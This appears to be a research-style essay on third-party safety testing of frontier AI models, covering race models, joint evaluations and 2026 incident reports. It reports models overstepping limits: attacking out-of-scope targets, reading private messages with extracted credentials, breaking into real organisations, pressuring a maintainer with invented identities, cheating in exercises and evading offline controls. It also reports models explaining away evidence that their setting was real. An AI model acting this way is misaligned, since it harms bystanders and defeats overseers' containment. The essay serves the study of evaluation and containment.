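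Safety work can also mislead people. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, misbehaved in public, which Microsoft could apparently have prevented with existing techniques. Guest and colleagues think the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't prevent it. Those techniques might not work on more capable systems, and the episode alerted people to the problem without doing much harm. Their argument depends on the harm having stayed small.

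For findings that could also advance capabilities, they suggest sharing only with people who work on safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. UK AISI could then pass a method to one lab's safety team without publishing it. They concede that secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check a finding or build on it, and that secrecy will often be the wrong choice. They are confident that public institutions can manage these problems well enough for their support of alignment work to do much more good than harm.

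### What competitors know about each other

Outside tests also show competitors how capable a model is. UK AISI's December report, for example, gave OpenAI's rivals a good idea of how well GPT-6.2 Astra attacks computer networks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compared races in which states know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close.

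Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is, on balance, less risky than private information, except in a highly decisive race, where even a small lead makes victory much more likely. Publishing test results would therefore usually lower risk, but could raise it if labs or states believe the winner will take everything.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving along the threshold together.

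The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold. Suppose that the hazard is constant and that a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, the firms can sustain either pacing or constant racing.

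Whether shared safety research encourages racing depends on what the research achieves. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. If shared work made it less dangerous to exceed the threshold and so cut the hazard to 0.4, then of the two, only racing would be an equilibrium. But shared work could also make the threshold rise faster. If g went up to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms facing a hazard of 0.45 could sustain pacing, where before they could only race. Roughly speaking, emergency shutdown methods lower the hazard, and alignment methods that let labs handle stronger models safely raise the threshold, though many real advances would do some of both.

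Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that races in private for a time L before its rival can see the result gains a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival then starts to race. At intermediate hazards, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor such as METR that works inside a developer with ongoing access. By reporting internal progress early, the evaluator removes much of the reward for racing in secret, which can reduce risk even if the evaluator finds no flaws in any model.

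Transparency doesn't always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and it isn't sure that its rival will ever stop. If it would learn quickly that its rival had stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only much faster detection restores it.

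### Dividing the work among competitors

Splitting an industry among more firms may reduce safety even if the industry's total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the split shifts those resources towards speed, according to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). If so, giving safety work to a body outside the race makes more sense than dividing it among the racers.

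Gan's own model follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of these figures is Gan's forecast.

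In the model, labs start by spending 5% of their computing power on safety research. Requiring every lab to spend 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 53.6%, so most of the danger would remain while the labs race. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can lower risk by improving safety work, but not by slowing the labs.

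Gan also concludes that if every lab published all its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. None of them could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, exposing that lab to all of the danger it added. Real labs publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals read the publications too. Publishing a single alignment method falls far short of the complete, immediate sharing that this result requires.

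Helping a single competitor can also raise risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually makes everyone safer, but if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes things worse. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the developer is free to be careful. A government that lends a favoured lab computing power for safety work should expect some of the benefit to go into performance, because the loan frees up the lab's own machines.

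### An experiment with human players

Race models assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people play instead. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play the same game, notes that this gives an average of nine rounds.

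Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would have a setback at the end and lose everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced half of the maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their separately measured attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

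"Drives" in the title is a strong word for the result, which comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way.

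Still, the pattern is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' account of the frustrated laggard, and it suggests that a race can push people who aren't especially fond of risk into unsafe choices. It is little evidence of how often a lab or a state would do the same, since a lab has a board, customers and regulators, and its decisions take months. The experiment also left out harm to everyone, the central feature of a race model, because players risked only their own earnings, and it gave them no way to share safety knowledge.

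The experiment offers indirect evidence on risk compensation. Participants with a maximum risk of 60% didn't choose Unsafe more often than those with 90%, which suggests that people don't always become bolder as the danger falls. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. Perhaps people respond to a large improvement in safety and ignore a moderate one.

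### Is anyone holding back?

Risk compensation can happen only if a competitor is currently holding back. A lab that already builds and releases the most powerful model it can has no restraint to give up, so making that model safer has only the direct effect of reducing risk. If all labs were like that, they could share safety knowledge without causing risk compensation.

On the speed of development, this describes 2026 fairly closely. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 people signed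 an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. A lab may slow down by itself after a scare, but these people want a restraint that they don't yet have.

Labs do hold back some capabilities when they release models. OpenAI turns off some of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards only for trusted customers, so most users get, in Stafford and colleagues' terms, a less powerful version of a technology that OpenAI has already built at full power. Better safeguards could lead labs to hold back less. If a lab had a classifier that it trusted to tell a network's defender from an attacker, it might well open the model's hacking abilities to far more people, and some attackers would get past the classifier.

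Some repairs don't have this effect. The refusals that SecureBio found missing were only a second line of defence, and OpenAI would probably have released the model at about the same time without the finding. The repair therefore likely reduced risk with almost no downside.

If the campaign for a slower pace succeeds, the objection will be much weaker. Labs would then be holding back development as well as release, and a shared method that made it less dangerous to outpace safety research could give one of them a reason to abandon the common pace. Labs that agree on a pace will therefore also have to agree on how much, if at all, a new safety method lets them speed up.

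## Joint tests: what a second tester adds

An outside test is worth the risk it brings only if it catches flaws that the developer missed. This is hard to document because outsiders rarely know everything the developer's own tests already found. GPT-6 Astra allows an unusually direct comparison. In 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI both examined whether the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go beyond what it was allowed to do, and they got opposite answers.

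### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Some of the figures appear in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. Astra's flagged acts included reading private messages with a credential it had extracted, and it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

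Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the scope of its assignment. The tests ran in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the model to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

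Both results can be right. Most of OpenAI's 54,218 tasks probably gave the model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation where an attack was likely. A model can break fewer rules than its predecessor overall but more in one kind of situation, and a broad average won't show the increase. AISI's test was useful because it differed so much from OpenAI's.

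The 29.2% is not a forecast of what Astra would do in ordinary use. AISI mainly worried that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, where a human supervisor might have refused. Astra sometimes took this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block such attacks, though AISI thought Astra might attempt them outside a simulation.

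OpenAI started rolling out Astra on 3 September, and AISI published these findings on 28 September. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The caution describes more fairly what OpenAI's tests could show, but customers were already using the model by then.

OpenAI had already concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber ability. AISI's December test, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, showed how reliable that ability was. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while Sol never succeeded. The five-hour break-in that made the news was faster than GPT-6.2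 Astra's median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A second tester makes errors of its own. AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured a router when setting up Zero Energy, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. It had also turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well inside the simulation. These errors made the models look somewhat more capable of breaking in from outside than the test could establish.

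The test may still have lowered risk, because people other than OpenAI could act on its results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and disconnect systems that don't need to be online. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

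### Findings and fixes

The British government says its tests lead to repairs. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, AI minister Kanishka Narayan describes working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely, but he doesn't name a model or a flaw. As a measure of progress, the release reports that the institute's staff needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

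AISI probably deserves some of the credit for the 40-fold improvement. By September 2025, it was describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as ongoing. But both companies also have their own staff working on safeguards and their own reasons to improve them. Nobody can compare these models with versions built without AISI's help, so we don't know how much AISI contributed.

SecureBio's report on the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that a test led to a repair, because it describes the flaw, lists the dates and includes the result of a retest. However, the flaw was only in a second line of defence.

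Public cases are also a selected sample. A developer has little reason to publicise a warning that it ignored, and a test that finds nothing rarely makes news. Some of the secrecy is justified. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust their results, but accepts that they should withhold details that would help an attacker. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a vaguely described flaw is serious or trivial. Before an outside test begins, a developer could make the evidence much stronger by giving a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. Anyone with access to that list and the tester's findings could then count how many new flaws the tester found.

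A finding also has to reach someone who can still change a decision. France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. By that standard, results that arrive after launch are less useful to the developer, though they may be just as useful to people defending their networks.

### Rivals as testers

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exchange. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine safety tests and human oversight. It used simulated settings, with some of the safeguards outside the models disabled. Both companies tested only models that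 were already public, so the exchange couldn't have stopped a dangerous release.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. VentureBeat reported that both labs found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted attempts to get round their safety rules, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Because the labs had developed their tests separately, their agreement is better evidence than two runs of the same test would have been.

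The exchange also bears on the critics' doubt about motives. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault, yet it rated two of its competitor's models at least as highly as its own. That is encouraging, but the labs had agreed to publish in parallel, so each knew that the other was writing about its models. Rivals may be less generous, or less welcome as testers, when a model is about to launch.

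What each lab learned beyond its own tests is less clear. Anthropic learned how its models compared with a competitor's, which it couldn't have done by testing only its own. Anthropic's tests found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's chat models, but OpenAI may already have known about some of it. When the results came out in August, OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-5, launched since the tests, showed substantial improvements in areas such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. The tests had taken place only that summer, so most of the work on GPT-5 was probably well under way before OpenAI saw Anthropic's results.

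A government institute can compare developers without competing with them. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the same set of expert-level hacking tasks in 2026. On average, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. These scores measure ability, so they don't replace the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, in which they mostly looked for a tendency to misbehave.

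### Whether testers agree

UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models before release as early as 2024, starting with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now renamed, has since tried to find out how well a larger group of institutes can run the same tests. Its first exercise used a single open model, Llama-3.1 405B, and focused on problems of method. A second exercise tested conversations in several languages.

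The third and largest exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The aim was again to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, and the paper identifies the models only by letter. The United States isn't listed as a participant, although the exercise used CAISI's version of one of the test sets.

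Singapore's institute led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). The other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results in languages their staff knew. A model passed by behaving safely, for example by refusing to create a false identity or by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. A model could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or doing it badly. Depending on the language, Model A passed roughly 33% to 57% of the tasks and Model B 14% to 35%.

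Japan's and Australia's institutes both checked Singapore's grades for the English tasks. Their pass rates for the tasks on sensitive information show how much human graders can differ over the same work. The last column gives the pass rates from an AI judge, a language model that graded the answers.

| English tasks on sensitive information | Model | Japan's graders | Australia's graders | AI judge |
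|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious request (29 tasks) | A | 31% | 34% | 45% |
| | B | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction (25 tasks) | A | 84% | 84% | 28% |
| | B | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Harmless request that could go wrong (25 tasks) | A | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| | B | 28% | 12% | 72% |

(Japan's institute warned that its letters might not match those in the main report, but its figures are close enough to Australia's to suggest that both mean the same two models.)

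The Japanese and Australian institutes' results never differed by more than one task, except on the harmless requests to Model B that could go wrong. Japan's graders passed seven of the answers to those requests, while Australia's passed three. Australia's institute said Model B scored low mainly because it failed to use its tools properly. Graders in the exercise also differed in how readily they marked an unclear case as impossible to assess, which may explain part of the gap.

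Both institutes still put Model A far ahead on those requests, whereas the AI judge put Model B slightly ahead. The judge also failed at least two-thirds of the Model A answers that human graders said had handled a hidden instruction safely. An institute that used only this judge for grading could have misjudged which model was safer. Across the languages, the better of two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, though not in Mandarin.

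Foreign partners contributed most in languages that the developer's staff may not speak. Korea's institute compared grades for the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 passes in English, 50 became failures in Korean, while only nine English failures became passes. Canada's institute found that both models refused one request for a fraudulent message in English but carried it out in Telugu, a language of southern India. It also warned that in some tasks the models seemed safer in Farsi than in English only because they were worse at following the hidden instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get more capable. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were 156 tasks per language, each run once, but a developer that tested only in English would have had no reason to suspect these differences.

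UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand. Together with the EU AI Office and Australia's institute, it ran two open models on two sets of hacking exercises and varied one setting at a time. The choice of exercises mattered most. In one set-up, Model E solved 67.5% of the tasks in a set called Intercode and only 10.5% of those in Cybench, so two institutes could give very different accounts of the same model just by choosing different sets. Rewording the prompt or taking away one tool had no significant effect on success. More randomness in the model's output reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. (The summary of findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

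Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. A keyword search of the Intercode runs found signs of such faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used this task would have underrated the models in the same way, and someone found the error only by reading the transcripts.

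One of the exercise's findings soon went out of date. Doubling the models' limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and in 2026 AISI showed that raising such limits changes measured ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about a thirtieth of the work, and AISI might have reported that the network was secure.

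### A common method

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside testers, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). Much of its advice would prevent problems that came up in the joint exercise. Testers should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model to find the most it can do. They should also check an AI judge's grades against human ones on a representative sample, keep full logs, and record whether safeguards were on.

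According to the guide, testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one part of the tasks, typically 70% to 80%, and report results only from tasks they didn't look at while adjusting. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to particular questions and overrate the model. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to bring out a model's abilities.

Testers should also compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, because a model can be degraded without producing any visible error. But a tester who investigates only disagreements will tend to correct the mistakes that make its results differ from the developer's and keep the ones they share. Had AISI treated OpenAI's favourable comparison of Astra and Sol as the expected answer, it might have spent its time looking for a fault in its own simulation.

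The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out how to interpret results, and tests of AI agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to misbehave, so it wouldn't have covered either of AISI's tests of Astra. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work. Testers of agents need advice on containment as well as measurement. On 28 July, five days after AISI announced the guide, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in the evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

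## Incident reports: failures during delegated testing

AISI's disclosure was the second of its kind within a week. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests with Irregular, a contractor that also tests models for OpenAI. In both cases, testing meant to assess a model's dangers put outsiders at risk. The two reports are therefore evidence of how well partners can contain the models they receive.

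### Anthropic and Irregular: a network that neither company had checked

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Irregular built the networks. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this, and the cause was a misunderstanding between them. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point, noting that the models didn't "escape".

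Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six that ended in a break-in. In four of the six, models broke into the same company, whose web address matched the name of the invented target. They took credentials and reached a database of live data. In the fifth, a model published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. The standard cyber safeguards were off in all six.

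Each company could have caught the fault at several points. Anthropic itself identifies most of them and thinks both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

| Stage | What Irregular could have checked | What Anthropic could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the exercise | Whether the invented company shared its name with a real website | Whether the prompt limited where the model could look for the flag |
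| Before the first run | Whether a machine on the network could reach the internet | Whether Irregular had proof that it couldn't |
| During the runs | Outgoing network traffic | The model's reasoning, for signs that it was online |
| Afterwards | Network logs | Transcripts |

The simplest check would have been to try opening a public website from one of the machines. Irregular normally looks up the names it invents, but it missed this match because the real site was little known.

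The division of labour made the fault hard to see, because Anthropic knew how the prompt described the network, while Irregular was in the best position to find out what the network allowed. Someone had to compare the two to notice the contradiction, and neither company says in its account whose job that was. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter of 2 September whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, had to review them. He had asked in August whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question. If nobody had the job, the companies were relying on each other without an agreement, and each could assume that the other had made sure the network was sealed.

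The attacks also looked like normal test activity, since the models were supposed to be attacking a company. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, explains that ordinary monitoring software flags most of what a model legitimately does in such an exercise. The real attacks happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size, but a random 5% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six.

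Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, the month of the earliest incident in the July report. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that the drive failed to cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Blocking outgoing traffic by default on Irregular's machines would have prevented the break-ins.

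Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The fault had gone unnoticed for three months but took about a day to find. The victims hadn't raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the attacks.

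Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, and had found and used credentials for it. Irregular says that the scenario affected "a few" of its customers, whom it doesn't name, and that their later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic first made public, so the disclosures are not independent evidence that outside testing often fails. They do show that a shared contractor can pass one mistake on to every lab it serves, although sharing the contractor also meant that one lab's search exposed the mistake for the others.

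Irregular's explanation is incomplete. The company traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Both accounts can be true if Irregular means only the scenario with the matching name, but then its post says little about the other two. Irregular also stresses that it has no evidence of a breach at any customer, but its customers are the labs, and the models broke into bystander organisations. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, calling the post "full of excuses".

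### What Anthropic corrected in September

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from Irregular's environments, bringing the total to seven runs. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so the problem had existed for at least six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

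Anthropic also revised its July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had based that view on the models' repeated statements in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that it was real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

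These results make the partner's task look harder than it did in July. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, so the company couldn't have warned Irregular. An outside tester has to contain a model with faults that even its developer doesn't know about, so it can't count on the model to stay within the exercise.

Anthropic has since resumed external cyber evaluations. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows. Testers should block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out, under close supervision. They should also make sure that the exercise can be solved; in two of the three incidents reported in July, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. The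 prompt should include an instruction stating what is off limits, and a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

Several of these practices leave records that a lab can inspect, such as the result of a connection test. Such records are useful evidence under Holmström's informativeness principle. The contract determines whether a partner must follow the practices and who pays if it ignores them.

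### UK AISI: an old risk judgement

AISI deliberately connected the network to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

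AISI designed and ran the exercise, so it was mostly responsible for containment. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the exercise's scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need that instruction. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

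The open connection was left over from earlier tests of less capable models, when AISI had judged that a more realistic test was worth the risk. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The failure doesn't quite fit critics' usual doubts about partners, because AISI had no apparent reason to be careless and has more money and expertise than most of its counterparts. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A lab or state that relies on a capable partner can still end up depending on a decision the partner made about weaker models.

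AISI also had reasons to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inside an exercise is less serious than attacking outsiders, but it showed that models were looking for routes their testers hadn't intended. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the same day. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July but didn't publish its findings until a week later, and its July report mentions no earlier warning to other testers. A quick warning to everyone testing Mythos 5 might have led AISI to close the connection in time, though on 23 July Anthropic was still working out what had happened.

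On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. But it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that used a less conspicuous connection might have continued for longer.

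On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, six days after AISI had contained the incident and one day before both organisations published their accounts. OpenAI then said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how partners notify it of incidents and how it assesses requests for internet access.

OpenAI's account also points to a risk of testing several labs' models in one place. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token, a kind of password, that another lab's agent had left in public. Agents in AISI's exercise left instructions that later agents found and followed. A developer testing only its own models would at least avoid exposing them to what a competitor's model left behind.

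In August, AISI promised network controls for its simulated networks, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and extra checks that each task is solvable. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made security changes and that some work remained. Tighter containment also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is in an exercise, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's simulation. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

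### Delegation or dangerous testing?

The Hugging Face incident happened without any outside tester. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in the company's internal cyber evaluations used a previously unknown software vulnerability to get around the controls meant to keep them offline. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, the connection was already open.

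OpenAI had built the test and held the logs, so no boundary between companies could have hidden the problem. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May, according to Casar's letter, which cites OpenAI's report. The company didn't recognise the significance of this in time. Information can get lost between teams within a company as well as between companies.

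In all these tests, a capable model with reduced safeguards worked on a hacking task that rewards persistence. All the tests had a route to the internet, whether by mistake, by design or through a vulnerability, and none had monitoring that stopped the model in time. This combination is dangerous whoever runs the test, so delegation can't be the main cause.

Delegation did contribute to the failure at Irregular. A single team that wrote the prompt and built the network would have been more likely to notice that the two contradicted each other. Anthropic also had a better record in its own sandboxes, the isolated environments it uses for tests. It checked its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. All four of its incidents came from environments built by one contractor. One contractor can't represent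 outside testers in general, and METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The division of work mattered less at AISI, because a lab running the same exercise with the same open connection would probably have had the same trouble.

The effect on total risk also depends on whether the lab would otherwise have run the same test in-house. If it would have, delegation only moves the hazard to another site, which may be better or worse secured; otherwise, the test adds a new hazard. Anthropic says that partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, so at least some of Irregular's tests were probably ones Anthropic would not have run itself.

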